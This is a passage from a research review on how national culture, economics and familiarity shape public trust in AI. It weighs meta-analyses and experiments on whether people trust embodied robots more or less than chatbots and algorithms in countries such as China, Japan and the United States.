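Howell found that poorer countries were more positive about AI, but Sidhu and colleagues found that, within countries, people with low incomes were less supportive of algorithms in government. So rich countries can't be warier simply because richer people are warier. Sidhu and colleagues also found that age, education, gender and income explained most of the variation in support between their 16 countries, which suggests that national culture explained little of it. But all 16 countries belong to the OECD, so the range of incomes and political systems was narrow.

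Emerging economies' lead may be partly an artefact of who answers surveys. Lucau and colleagues note that Gillespie and colleagues' online panels in these countries over-represent young, urban and university-educated people. The 38-country study and Kiss and Rosa-García's analysis both rely on those panels, so they are not independent evidence.

The pattern is less regular in World Values Survey data. Flanders and Nungsari sorted their 24 countries into three groups by people's values. Among people with an opinion, 66% judged AI favourably in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. The share was 57% in a group that includes Kenya, Pakistan and Peru, and 61% in a mostly rich group that includes Japan, Sweden and the United States. If low income simply made people more positive, the share should have been higher in the second group than in the third.

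Labour shortages offer a more specific economic explanation. A robot can fill a vacancy in an ageing country with too few carers, but the same robot takes somebody's job in a country with many unemployed young people. This could explain comfort with robots in Japan and South Korea without reference to Shinto. It would also predict similar comfort in Germany, another ageing country, and Germans and Japanese do differ only slightly in their acceptance of a cleaning robot.

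South Korea complicates the argument, because South Koreans are comfortable with driverless cars and surgical robots but overwhelmingly expect AI to destroy jobs. Perhaps they distinguish between a machine they would use as a patient or passenger and one that competes with them for work. A shortage of care workers would also do little to reassure people in other occupations, such as accountants. To test the argument, researchers would need to compare attitudes between occupations or regions with many vacancies and those with few, and none of these cross-country studies did so.

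### Familiarity through use

People may also trust AI more once they have used it. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which summarises Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 80% of people in emerging economies use AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. About half of people in emerging economies have had some AI training or education, compared with a third in advanced ones. People who know more about AI also trust it more.

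Kiss and Rosa-García's results suggest that familiarity with AI could explain much of democracy's apparent effect on trust. Adjusting for AI knowledge, confidence in using AI and training cut the link between democracy and trust from 0.18 points to 0.05, while adjusting for income and demographics cut it only to 0.09. But people who already trust AI are more likely to use it and to sign up for a course, so trust may come before familiarity.

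Gillespie and colleagues' panels seem to exaggerate AI use in Romania, and perhaps in other emerging economies. In the panels, slightly more Romanians than Danes used AI at least every few months (62% against 57%). But Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveyed the whole population aged 16 to 74 and found that 48% of Danes and only 18% of Romanians had used generative AI in the previous three months. The surveys asked different questions, but that probably doesn't fully explain so large a reversal.

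In Denmark, too, trust in AI has not risen with use. A survey that Lucau and colleagues cite found that private use of generative AI rose from 33% in October 2023 to 62% in December 2025, while the survey's index of trust in AI stayed at 0.41. This is better evidence than a comparison of users with non-users, because it follows one country while use rose rapidly. Experience can also teach people what chatbots get wrong.

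The best-known measure of exposure to robots is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) cites International Federation of Robotics figures for 2023, when South Korea had 1,012, Germany 415, Japan 397 and the United States 295. South Korea's lead fits the comfort with machines that South Koreans report in surveys. But Japan had slightly fewer robots per worker than Germany, so these figures give no reason to expect the Japanese to be unusually comfortable with robots. Most people never meet a factory robot, so the number of robots in shops, hospitals and homes would be a better measure of everyday familiarity.

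### What each explanation predicts for bodies

Most of the evidence above concerns AI in general or software, but the explanations lead to different predictions about whether people would accept AI more readily if it had a body.

| Explanation | Agents it favours | Where a body should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of people and officials | Impersonal software | Where people trust officials |
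| Respect for authority | Whatever the authorities approve of | Nowhere in particular |
| Labour shortage | Robots that do physical work | Ageing countries with many vacancies |
| Familiarity | Whatever is common locally | Where people often meet robots |

People who substitute AI for officials they distrust favour impersonal agents, whether or not those agents have a body. A red-light camera is a physical device, but it may appeal to people who distrust the police because it treats every driver alike. A robot clerk with a face and a friendly manner, however, might remind people of the officials they hoped to avoid.

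None of these studies tests whether distrustful societies prefer software to robots. The closest evidence is a European Union survey cited by Lucau and colleagues, in which 86% of Danes but only 55% of Romanians had a positive view of robots and AI at work. People in the two countries trust AI in general about equally, so Romanians may be less enthusiastic when a question mentions robots, as substitution predicts. But the survey question covered robots and AI together and concerned work rather than trust. Danes may also have been more positive because they feel more secure in their jobs.

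Respect for authority should raise acceptance of a police robot and a government loan algorithm about equally. A study could test this by varying both whether the machine has a body and whether the government has approved it, but none of the studies above did. The labour-shortage prediction is also untested. A shortage of carers should raise acceptance of care robots more than chatbots, because a chatbot can't help someone out of bed. A shortage of office workers should instead raise acceptance of software.

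Experience is the only explanation that researchers have tested with a particular robot. Zeng and colleagues compared Germany and Japan and found that Germans had more experience with robots. In both countries, their statistical model linked this experience to acceptance of a cleaning robot indirectly, through other attitudes. These findings fit the idea that people accept what they know, and suggest that Japan's reputation is a poor guide to how much contact its people have with robots. But Zeng and colleagues did not ask about chatbots, so their results cannot show whether experience with robots increases acceptance of robots more than acceptance of software.

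## Whether a body makes people trust AI more or less

A study of one robot, such as Zeng and colleagues' work on the cleaning machine, cannot show how much the robot's body matters. Several meta-analyses come closer because they cover experiments on both robots and software. They could supply an average effect of embodiment as a baseline for comparing countries, but they disagree about whether a body makes people respond better or worse to AI.

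### Conflicting meta-analyses

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Each effect size is the difference between people's average responses to AI and to a human in the same role, measured in standard deviations. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for a personal approach. Otherwise they favoured the human by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI for predicting a product's sales. They are reluctant to rely on it to diagnose skin cancer, even though it does this at least as well as a doctor, because they want a diagnosis tailored to them.

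MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis in which the preference for AI was stronger for tangible robots than for intangible algorithms.

In *Not all AI is created equal*, by contrast, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found that people responded most negatively to embodied AI. Compared with responses to humans, the average effect size was −0.83 for robots, −0.24 for algorithms and −0.22 for AI assistants (*Descriptive Statistics*, the output of their analysis). If responses follow a bell curve, a random person judging a robot would respond more favourably than a random person judging a human about 28% of the time, compared with 43% for algorithms.

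The gap is large, but only 13 of the 440 effect sizes concern robots. The 95% confidence interval for robots runs from about −1.2 to −0.5, so chance alone probably does not explain the gap, but a few experiments that gave robots unpopular jobs could explain it.

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, have far more evidence on robots. They pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 experiments on how customers respond to machines and to human staff, and 264 of these concern robots. The effect sizes are correlations, with negative values meaning that people responded worse to the machine. The average was −0.167 for robots and −0.110 for chatbots and algorithms together, a difference that is only just significant (p = .042). These averages are roughly −0.34 and −0.22 standard deviations, so the response to robots was worse by about 0.12. The difference between robots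 and chatbots alone was not significant (p = .157).

A fourth meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), does not separate robots from software. Its 287 effect sizes average −0.15. Its closest measure of physical form is a code for AI that looks human or uses humanlike language, which applies to only 18 of the effect sizes. Such AI did worse by 0.38 standard deviations after adjustment for other study features, but without the adjustment the difference was 0.15 and not significant. A chatbot with a chatty style and a robot with a face could both receive this code, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of having a body.

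### Why the meta-analyses can disagree

The example of the two hospitals compares a robot directly with a chatbot, but the meta-analyses mostly rely on indirect comparisons. In effect, one hospital compares a robot with a nurse, another compares a chatbot with a doctor, and the researchers compare the two differences.

Let R be the average response to robots and H₁ the average response to the humans in the robot experiments. Let S be the average response to software and H₂ the average response to the humans in the software experiments. The meta-analyses compare R − H₁ with S − H₂, and the difference between these gaps is:

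(R − H₁) − (S − H₂) = (R − S) − (H₁ − H₂)

The embodiment effect is the difference between how people respond to robots and how they respond to algorithms. When one set of experiments compares robots with humans and another compares algorithms with humans, the difference between their results equals this effect only if people respond equally well to the humans in both sets. Suppose that robots are compared with waiters and algorithms with doctors, and that people rate the doctors more highly. Robots will then seem to have an advantage even if people rate them exactly the same as algorithms, because the algorithms were compared with more highly rated humans.

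Whether AI is compared with human experts or non-experts makes a considerable difference. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, AI did worse than experts by 0.27 standard deviations but no worse than non-experts (a difference of 0.01). The gap between AI and experts is more than twice the gap between robots and software in Gelbrich and colleagues' data.

R − S can also mislead because robots and software tend to do different jobs. Suppose people rate AI well for delivering luggage (0.1 for a robot and 0.2 for software that sends a porter) and badly for choosing whom to hire (−0.6 for a robot and −0.5 for software). If 90% of the robot experiments are about luggage and 80% of the software experiments are about hiring, robots average 0.03 and software averages −0.36. A meta-analysis comparing these averages would find that a body helps, even though software scores 0.1 higher in both jobs.

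Differences between jobs may also have affected the comparison of robots and algorithms in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis. At least eight of the articles are about hiring, and others are about medical diagnosis, university admissions and police decisions, where people want someone to consider their individual case. The work on robots includes restaurant and hotel service. Qin and colleagues did rate how far each decision called for a personal approach, but jobs differ in many other ways. Their division into tangible robots and intangible algorithms is also awkward for the several articles on self-driving cars, which are tangible but not what most people would call robots.

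In Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average was −0.80 in transport, −0.45 in law and public safety and only −0.12 in business operations and management. If robots more often did dangerous jobs, their low average may be partly due to the danger.

Gelbrich and colleagues' finding of a small gap is probably the most informative of these results, because they have about twenty times as many effect sizes on robots as Zehnle and colleagues and report chatbots separately from algorithms. But they included only settings that resemble customer service, so their results may not apply to a police robot or a military drone.

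### Warmth, competence and trust

Gelbrich and colleagues also separated several kinds of response. The table gives the average correlation for each, compared with human staff.

| Response | Robots | Chatbots | Algorithms | Reliable differences between machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the agent seems | −0.639 | −0.147 | −0.373 | Robots lowest, chatbots highest |
| How warm it seems | −0.382 | −0.054 | −0.169 | Robots lower than both |
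| How competent it seems | −0.199 | −0.132 | −0.087 | None |
| Appraisals of the agent, such as trust | −0.205 | −0.237 | −0.152 | None |
| Appraisals of the firm, such as satisfaction | −0.057 | −0.060 | −0.087 | None |

Robots clearly do worse than software on how humanlike and warm they seem. Gelbrich and colleagues suggest this is because people can see a robot is a machine, whereas a chatbot's messages look much like a person's. Appraisals of the agent are the closest category to trust. Robots do no worse than software on these, and chatbots have the lowest average. So even the meta-analysis with the best evidence of a penalty for bodies does not show that people trust robots less than chatbots.

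Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, interprets Gelbrich and colleagues and Zehnle and colleagues as both showing that machines fall short mainly in how people feel about and perceive them. This fits Zehnle and colleagues' results for AI in general, which were −0.31 for emotional responses and −0.11 for judgements of things like performance.

Gelbrich and colleagues found no reliable penalty for machines in what people did, such as choosing an agent or buying from it. They conclude that customers have reservations about machines but behave towards them as they would towards human staff. The evidence is reasonable for algorithms, with 48 effect sizes on behaviour towards the agent itself. For robots there are only three, and the margin of error includes both a large penalty and a large advantage. Including purchases and other behaviour brings the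 total for robots to only 16.

A meta-analysis by Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI was 0.27 standard deviations lower when studies measured behaviour than when they measured attitudes, after adjustment for other features of the studies. Without the adjustment, there was no significant difference.

### Appearance and the job

A humanlike appearance had opposite effects on how people responded to robots and chatbots. Two coders rated how human each agent looked on a scale from 1 to 9. In Gelbrich and colleagues' statistical model, each extra point improved responses to robots by 0.031 and worsened responses to chatbots by 0.045. Appearance made no clear difference for algorithms.

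A robot's appearance may affect people's responses more than the fact that it has a body. A rise of two standard deviations in human likeness (about 3.6 points) improves the predicted response by 0.11, about twice the average gap between robots and software.

For chatbots, predicted responses follow a curve and are worst at about 5.8 on the scale, roughly where cartoonish or stylised characters fall. Gelbrich and colleagues argue that a simple icon is enough for a chatbot because its purpose is to talk, and that a character distracts from the conversation.

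They found no similar dip for robots, although Mori's uncanny valley was originally about robots. This does not show that people welcome lifelike androids, because probably few of the robots looked almost human. The average rating for human likeness across all kinds of agent was only 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Castelo and Sarvary's American participants were much less comfortable with the lifelike Nadine than with Jibo or Kuri. Making a plain robot look somewhat more human may still help.

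A name improved responses to robots by 0.217 and to chatbots by 0.189. When a robot had a name and everything else was at its average, the predicted response was almost the same as for human staff (a difference of −0.017). Naming a robot takes little effort, and the result suggests that much of the robots' disadvantage is not an inevitable result of having a body.

The job also matters, and its effect differs between robots and algorithms. Robots did better in quick, repetitive work and in tasks that involve navigating a space, but much worse where people were trying to improve themselves, such as by learning a skill. Gelbrich and colleagues suggest that a robot's lack of empathy could embarrass learners in front of others. Algorithms did worse in expert roles, such as a doctor's.

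An embarrassing situation, such as buying an antifungal treatment, made people prefer chatbots to human staff. Gelbrich and colleagues found no such benefit for robots, possibly because other people are nearby when a customer talks to a robot in a shop. However, *The Robot Human Paradox* (Oliveira Santini, 2025), a meta-analysis of 147 effect sizes on customer service by robots, found that robots outperform humans in embarrassing situations. Like Gelbrich and colleagues, it found that a human shape helps robots.

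By contrast, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* that travellers are more averse to AI that is embodied or highly humanlike, but that this aversion weakens or reverses in standardised hotels. A body may therefore make travellers more willing to accept a robot that carries suitcases to a hotel room, but less willing to accept one that guides them on an expensive holiday.

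### Changes over time

People's responses to AI have improved over time. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.42 for studies published between 2015 and 2019 but only −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. In the later period, judgements of matters such as performance no longer favoured humans (0.02). Li and colleagues also found rising acceptance.

Gelbrich and colleagues tested the trend separately for each kind of machine. The penalty shrank for chatbots (an estimate of 0.198, p = .030) and algorithms (0.049, p = .045) but not detectably for robots (0.095, p = .335). They suggest that robots are hard to design and still unfamiliar to most people, and that their robot studies, which start in 2016, cover too short a period to show improvement.

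The estimated improvement in attitudes is larger for robots than for algorithms, but it is not statistically significant because its margin of error is about four times as wide. The data are compatible with attitudes to robots improving as fast as attitudes to software, or not improving at all.

Gelbrich and colleagues searched for studies until June 2023, the latest studies in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis are also from 2023, and the latest articles Qin and colleagues list are from 2022. Most of the experiments therefore took place before many people had used ChatGPT or similar tools. If familiarity improves trust, trust in software has probably grown more since then than trust in robots, because far more people have used a chatbot than have interacted with a robot. The average embodiment effect could now be more negative than these meta-analyses imply.

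### The same task with and without a body

Experiments that give a robot and a software agent the same task avoid the problem of different human benchmarks. In *Robots Playing Fair?* (Biswas and Murray, 2025), 71 people played rock-paper-scissors with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. They trusted Pepper significantly more, and winning or losing did not significantly affect their trust.

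A companion paper by Biswas and Murray, *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement*, gives average trust scores of 4.18 for Pepper and 3.87 for Alexa, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference in engagement was twice as large (4.30 versus 3.65), so some of the extra trust may have come from people having more fun with Pepper.

Rock-paper-scissors also favours a body, because both players must commit to a move at the same moment. A player can watch a robot's movements but has to trust a voice assistant to report its choice honestly. Biswas and Murray credit Pepper's physical actions and cues with making the game seem fairer. A body offers no similar advantage in a loan application or a medical question. Besides their bodies, Pepper and Alexa have different voices, and Alexa is much more familiar.

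In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) controlled the voice more carefully. Participants watched a video of someone interacting with either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot. Both devices were tested with the same four voices, which differed in how human they sounded, and each video used one of them. Two questionnaires measured trust. One asked about qualities people look for in each other, such as benevolence and integrity, and the other about qualities they look for in technology, such as reliability.

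Neither the body nor the voice significantly affected trust. Both affected how humanlike the agent seemed, and the voice may have mattered more than the body. Gelbrich and colleagues found the same pattern in their meta-analysis, where robots and software differed in human likeness but not in how people appraised them. Making an agent seem more human evidently does not guarantee that people will trust it more.

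The main weakness is that participants watched the robot on video, so any effect of physical presence would be lost. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 1,944 participants, describes earlier findings on how much physical presence matters as mixed. The results of both experiments may therefore be correct, if a body raises trust when people play against a robot in person but makes no difference on video.

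A body probably has a small effect on trust on average, and whether it raises or lowers trust seems to depend on what the agent does. The meta-analyses and the two experiments don't support a general rule that people trust robots more or less than software.

### What the comparisons between countries leave out

The average effect could be small even if a body greatly increases trust in some countries and greatly reduces it in others. The meta-analyses include studies from several countries, so they could in principle reveal this pattern, but their tests of national differences have been limited.

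Qin and colleagues tested four characteristics of countries, using World Bank data: the unemployment rate, economic output per person, the share of people aged 25 and over with higher education, and the share of people who use the internet. People appreciated AI more in countries with lower unemployment. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, told MIT that this makes sense because people who fear that AI will replace them are less likely to embrace it.

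The finding supports the economic explanation of national attitudes, but Qin and colleagues did not test competing explanations. None of their four measures covers animism, beliefs about human uniqueness, respect for authority or trust in officials. Internet use measures experience with technology, but not how often people encounter robots.

Unemployment also predicts people's preference for AI over humans, whatever form the AI takes. To test the labour-shortage argument, researchers would have to check whether robots' advantage over software grows as unemployment falls, preferably in occupations where a robot could fill the vacancies.

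Comparisons of whole regions give three different answers:

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | English-speaking countries with others | AI does better in English-speaking countries, by 0.19 standard deviations |
| Zehnle and colleagues | America, Europe and Asia | No significant differences |
| Peng and colleagues | Western tourists with others | Western tourists resist AI more |

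Zehnle and colleagues' result is weak evidence that the regions are alike, because only 34 of their effect sizes come from Asia and 186 have no recorded region.

Li and colleagues' result is surprising but compatible with opinion polls, which find the most distrust of AI in rich English-speaking countries. The polls measure trust in AI by itself, while the meta-analysis measures the gap between trust in AI and trust in a human. Americans could trust AI less than people elsewhere and still show a smaller gap if they also trust human advisers less. The studies may also have covered different tasks.

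These regional comparisons don't separate robots from software, so they concern warmth towards AI in general. Gelbrich and colleagues' collection would allow a first test of whether the effect of a body differs by region. It classifies each machine as a robot, a chatbot or an algorithm, and of the participants whose region they could identify, about 34% were in Asia and 48% in North America. But they did not test region as a factor, and even if they had, the robots in Asia and the chatbots in North America might have had quite different jobs. Experiments that vary both the body and the country while keeping the task the same would give a clearer answer.

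## Whether a body matters more in some countries than in others

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the effect of embodiment differs by country. They asked each participant, in China and the United States, about their trust in both embodied and disembodied AI. Other cross-country studies compare robots with on-screen characters, or humanlike agents with plainer ones, so their evidence is less direct.

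### Trust in both kinds of AI in China and the United States

Zhang and colleagues expected a body to raise trust in AI more in China than in the United States, reasoning that East Asians more readily see technology as social. They surveyed 289 Chinese and 288 American adults online between September 2024 and March 2025. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how trustworthy they found each kind of AI and several groups of people.

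| What participants rated | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, familiar relatives and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 | 0.16 |
| Embodied AI | 4.05 | 3.46 | 0.59 |
| Disembodied AI | 3.87 | 3.26 | 0.61 |
| Unfamiliar relatives and ordinary friends | 3.21 | 3.21 | 0.00 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 | 0.05 |

People in China and the United States trusted embodied AI slightly more than disembodied AI, and the difference was almost the same in both countries. Trust was 4.05 for embodied AI and 3.87 for disembodied AI in China, a difference of 0.18, compared with 3.46 and 3.26 in the United States, a difference of 0.20. The interaction between country and embodiment was therefore 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02.

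Zhang and colleagues do not report this interaction or its margin of error, so the figures here are a calculation from their published averages, standard deviations and correlations. Each person rated both kinds of AI, and people who trusted one tended to trust the other (the correlation was 0.60 in China and 0.65 in the United States). The variance of the difference between a person's two ratings is therefore:

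variance = (SD of E)² + (SD of D)² − 2 × correlation × (SD of E) × (SD of D)

The variance of the difference is 0.71² + 0.70² − 2 × 0.60 × 0.71 × 0.70 = 0.40 for China and 1.10² + 1.09² − 2 × 0.65 × 1.10 × 1.09 = 0.84 for the United States. Dividing each variance by the number of participants, adding the results and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.066. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −0.15 to 0.11.

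The data are therefore compatible with a body adding up to 0.11 points more trust in China than in the United States, or up to 0.15 points less. Both figures are small next to the gap of about 0.6 points between the two countries' trust in each kind of AI. If a body had raised trust by 0.18 points in China and not at all in the United States, a study of this size would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

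The gap of 0.6 points is unlikely to come from a general Chinese habit of giving higher ratings, because the two samples rated ordinary friends and strangers almost identically. Education might explain part of the gap, since 96% of the Chinese participants had at least an undergraduate degree, compared with 71% of the Americans. But education would affect the interaction only if the importance of a body varied with education.

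The American ratings were more spread out. Measured in each country's own standard deviations, the embodiment effects are 0.26 in China and 0.18 in the United States, which makes the interaction slightly positive instead of slightly negative, though still well within the margin of error.

### Why the survey could have missed a difference

The survey's examples put smart speakers in both the embodied and disembodied categories. Participants who noticed this would have had less reason to rate the two differently, which would shrink the measured embodiment effect. The speaker in the disembodied category, Tmall Genie, is a Chinese product, so the overlap probably affected Chinese participants more. If it reduced the measured Chinese effect by a third and left the American one unchanged, the true Chinese effect would be 0.27 and the interaction 0.07, which is still small.

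A more serious problem is that none of the embodied examples, such as drones and robot vacuum cleaners, was a humanoid or a robot meant for care or companionship. These are the robots that East Asian traditions supposedly make easier to accept, so Chinese participants could trust a robot carer much more than Americans do without this showing up in a rating of "Embodied Artificial Intelligence".

Ge and colleagues' Chinese participants were much more likely than the European Americans to want an ideal AI to have a tangible form. This can be consistent with the lack of an interaction, because someone can want future AI to have a body without trusting today's drones more than today's chatbots. Ge and colleagues also asked people to choose between two descriptions. A modest preference is enough to decide such a choice, but it might move a trust rating by only a fraction of a point.

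Ratings from a single question are also noisy. The interval of −0.15 to 0.11 already reflects this noise, but it does not correct for participants who misunderstood the categories.

### Whether Chinese people judge robots as they judge people

A body could raise trust by the same amount in both countries for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that only the Chinese participants judged robots somewhat as they judge people. They base this on a statistical model of how the experience of being deceived relates to trust. The model includes two personal traits that might link that experience to trust. Trust propensity is a general readiness to trust others, and risk propensity is a willingness to take social and financial risks.

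The Chinese participants with higher trust propensity had more trust in every group of people and in embodied AI, but not reliably in disembodied AI. Among the Americans, trust propensity predicted trust in people but not in either kind of AI. If a general readiness to trust others extends to robots only in China, Chinese people may well treat robots a little like people.

However, this argument is based on which links were statistically significant in each sample. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the links differed between the countries. The standard error for the link between trust propensity and embodied AI is 0.01 in China and 0.09 in the United States. The two samples' scores therefore appear to be on different scales, so one country's published coefficient cannot be subtracted from the other's.

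The trust-propensity scale also worked much less well in the United States. Its reliability, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how consistently the items measure the same thing, was 0.72 in China but only 0.26 in the United States. Low reliability weakens a scale's observed correlations with other measures, roughly in proportion to the square root of the reliability. If trust propensity had a true correlation of 0.20 with trust in embodied AI in both countries, the observed correlation would be about 0.17 in China and 0.10 in the United States. With just under 290 people in each sample, a correlation has to exceed about 0.12 to be significant at the 5% level, so the same link would tend to be significant in China but not in the United States.

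Zhang and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because the scale was reliable enough to predict how much Americans trusted their families, friends and strangers. If it had been as closely related to their trust in robots, the study would probably have found the link. The American result is therefore some evidence that trust in AI differs from trust in people, but weak evidence that this difference is specific to Americans.

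The evidence on risk is no stronger. In China, people who were willing to take social risks, which can damage relationships or reputation, trusted embodied AI more. Willingness to take financial risks predicted trust in disembodied AI. But trust in embodied AI did not differ significantly in its links to social and financial risk-taking (p = .87), which weakens Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that Chinese people see robots in terms of relationships.

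Zhang and colleagues also say that in China only trust propensity, not risk propensity, connected the experience of deception with trust in embodied AI. But they set out to treat a connection as significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and the interval for risk propensity, −0.028 to −0.001, did. The interval for risk propensity also excluded zero for disembodied AI, so the patterns for the two kinds of AI in China differed less than they describe.

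Several of the Chinese results also disappeared when Zhang and colleagues allowed for how often participants used each kind of AI. They had this information for all the Americans but only 146 of the Chinese participants. In this smaller group, having been deceived no longer predicted trust in AI, and willingness to take social risks no longer predicted trust in robots. Believing that most people are honest also no longer significantly changed how either trait related to trust in embodied AI. The American results stayed the same.

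Zhang and colleagues point out that a smaller sample makes real effects harder to detect, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates also moved closer to zero. The coefficient for deception shrank from −0.06 to −0.03 for embodied AI and from −0.08 to −0.01 for disembodied AI. Familiarity with AI may account for some of what looked like a cultural difference, although the 146 people might also have been unusual in some other way. The idea that Chinese people judge robots by the standards they use for people is plausible, but it needs a study designed to test it.

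### Robots and avatars in Japan and the Netherlands

Diana and colleagues used implicit association tests to compare reactions to robots and to avatars (computer-generated people shown from the chest up). One test compared robots with humans, and the other compared avatars with humans. The first experiment had 164 participants and the second had 156, about half of them Japanese and half Dutch. Participants saw human faces typical of their own country in the first experiment and of the other country in the second.

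The tests give a score from −2 to 2. A positive score means a participant associates humans with good words more readily than they do robots or avatars, so a lower score is more favourable to the artificial agent.

| Experiment | Participants | Robots | Avatars | Advantage of robots over avatars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Japanese | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1 | Dutch | 0.33 | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| 2 | Japanese | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
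| 2 | Dutch | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Participants of both nationalities tended to favour humans. Diana and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the nationalities or between robots and avatars, and concluded that neither culture nor embodiment influenced implicit attitudes. But embodiment could still matter more in one country than in the other even if neither factor has a clear effect by itself, and they do not report testing whether the advantage of robots over avatars differed between the countries.

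The averages suggest that having a body might have helped more in Japan than in the Netherlands. The robots' advantage over avatars was 0.14 larger in Japan in the first experiment and 0.07 larger in the second. The confidence intervals that Diana and colleagues give for the overall difference between robots and avatars imply a rough 95% interval for this difference between countries of about 0.03 to 0.25 in the first experiment and −0.04 to 0.18 in the second. Combining the two experiments gives a difference of about 0.11, or a third of a standard deviation, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.19.

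This is the best sign in any of these studies that a body might help more in East Asia, but nobody planned the comparison in advance, and when many comparisons are possible, one can easily look significant by chance. Dropout was also high. Only 162 of the 389 Japanese people who signed up completed the tests, compared with 158 of the 280 Dutch people. In the first experiment, the Japanese participants were on average about six years older than the Dutch ones. In the second, where the average ages were similar, the interaction was only half as large.

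The pictures are another problem because the avatars looked much more human than the robots. Half of the robots had no human features, and the other half had only features such as a head, eyes and limbs. Japanese participants might have reacted more favourably to the robots because they have bodies, or less favourably to the avatars because they are artificial human faces. Separating these explanations would have required avatars that looked like the robots, such as animated drawings of the same machines.

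Diana and colleagues also gave participants the NARS. In each experiment, Dutch participants were more negative than Japanese ones on one of its three parts. The difference was on the part about robots with emotions in the first experiment and the part about dealing with robots in the second.

NARS scores did not correlate with implicit attitudes to avatars in either country, but among the Dutch they did correlate with implicit attitudes to robots. Unease about robots may therefore be fairly separate from feelings about on-screen characters. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, trust in one kind of AI was closely related to trust in the other. People may give similar answers to two adjacent questions about "artificial intelligence" even if they react differently to the machines themselves.

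### Differences in how people react to humanlike agents

The evidence that countries differ in how people react to a humanlike appearance is much stronger. Castelo and Sarvary tested the interaction between country and human likeness directly and found it significant in all three of their experiments (p = .019, p < .001 and p = .001). In the first experiment, Americans' comfort on an 11-point scale was 2.33 points lower with the lifelike android Nadine than with the plain robot Kuri, while Japanese participants' comfort was 0.75 points lower. The difference between the two countries' drops was 1.58 points in that experiment and 1.65 in the second.

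The two experiments agreed closely even though the Japanese participants answered in English in the first and in Japanese in the second, so the choice of language evidently did not create the result. Interest in buying the robots followed the same pattern in the first experiment. Americans' average interest fell from 5.76 for Kuri to 3.06 for Nadine, while Japanese participants' interest fell only from 5.00 to 4.08.

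But Jibo, Kuri, Nadine and Pepper all have bodies, so these experiments cannot show what difference a body makes. They are compatible with the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which found no interaction. Culture may affect how people feel about a machine that resembles a person but have little influence on how they feel about a vacuum cleaner or a drone.

Other studies aren't fully consistent with a general Japanese tolerance for human likeness. In *Perceived Comfortableness of Anthropomorphized Robots in U.S. and Japan* (2017), Americans reported more comfort than Japanese participants after reading a story about a robot with varying numbers of humanlike features. In the first of Diana and colleagues' experiments, Dutch participants slightly preferred humanlike robots to machinelike ones and Japanese participants did not, but the second experiment found no such difference. The "humanlike"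 robots in those experiments were far less lifelike than Nadine. Europeans may find a robot more appealing if it has a head and limbs, even if artificial skin and hair make it less appealing.

Kim and Yoo (2021), in *Cross-cultural comparison of preferences for the external appearance of artificial intelligence agents*, asked 823 people in five countries to rate two-dimensional and three-dimensional characters that could represent the AI in a self-driving car. The characters differed in appearance, but none had a physical body. South Koreans, Chinese people and Americans preferred the flatter, less realistic characters, while Brazilians and Russians preferred the three-dimensional ones. Some of these preferences were not statistically significant.

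The country groupings do not fit easily into a simple division between East and West. Kim and Yoo suggest that Christianity explains the preference for less realistic characters, including in South Korea and China, where they say it has a large or growing following. But they also describe Brazil and Russia, the two countries where people preferred more realism, as influenced by Christian thought. They propose that functional illiteracy might explain the Brazilian result and offer no explanation for the Russian one.

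The largest recent experiment also tested software. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with different versions of the same chatbot. Some versions had a human name and icon, an informal style and humanlike pauses. Others had a robot icon and replied quickly in neutral language. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot was warm and asked friendly questions. Participants then played a trust game for real rewards, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI.

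Across the six countries, participants found the most humanlike version of the AI more human than the plainest one but trusted it no more in the game. The difference in trust was 0.002 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.2. Other results seemed to vary by country. Brazilians said they trusted AI more after using more humanlike versions, while Japanese participants said they trusted it less after using the version with a human name and style but no added warmth.

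The Japanese reaction is surprising if people in Japan more readily accept machines as social partners. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that familiarity with humanlike machines may make Japanese users quicker to notice when a machine's friendliness is fake. If so, a humanlike appearance could be less of a disadvantage for a robot in Japan than in the United States, while a humanlike manner could be more of a disadvantage for a chatbot. Adding a body might then have quite different effects in the two countries, depending on how the chatbot and the robot behave.

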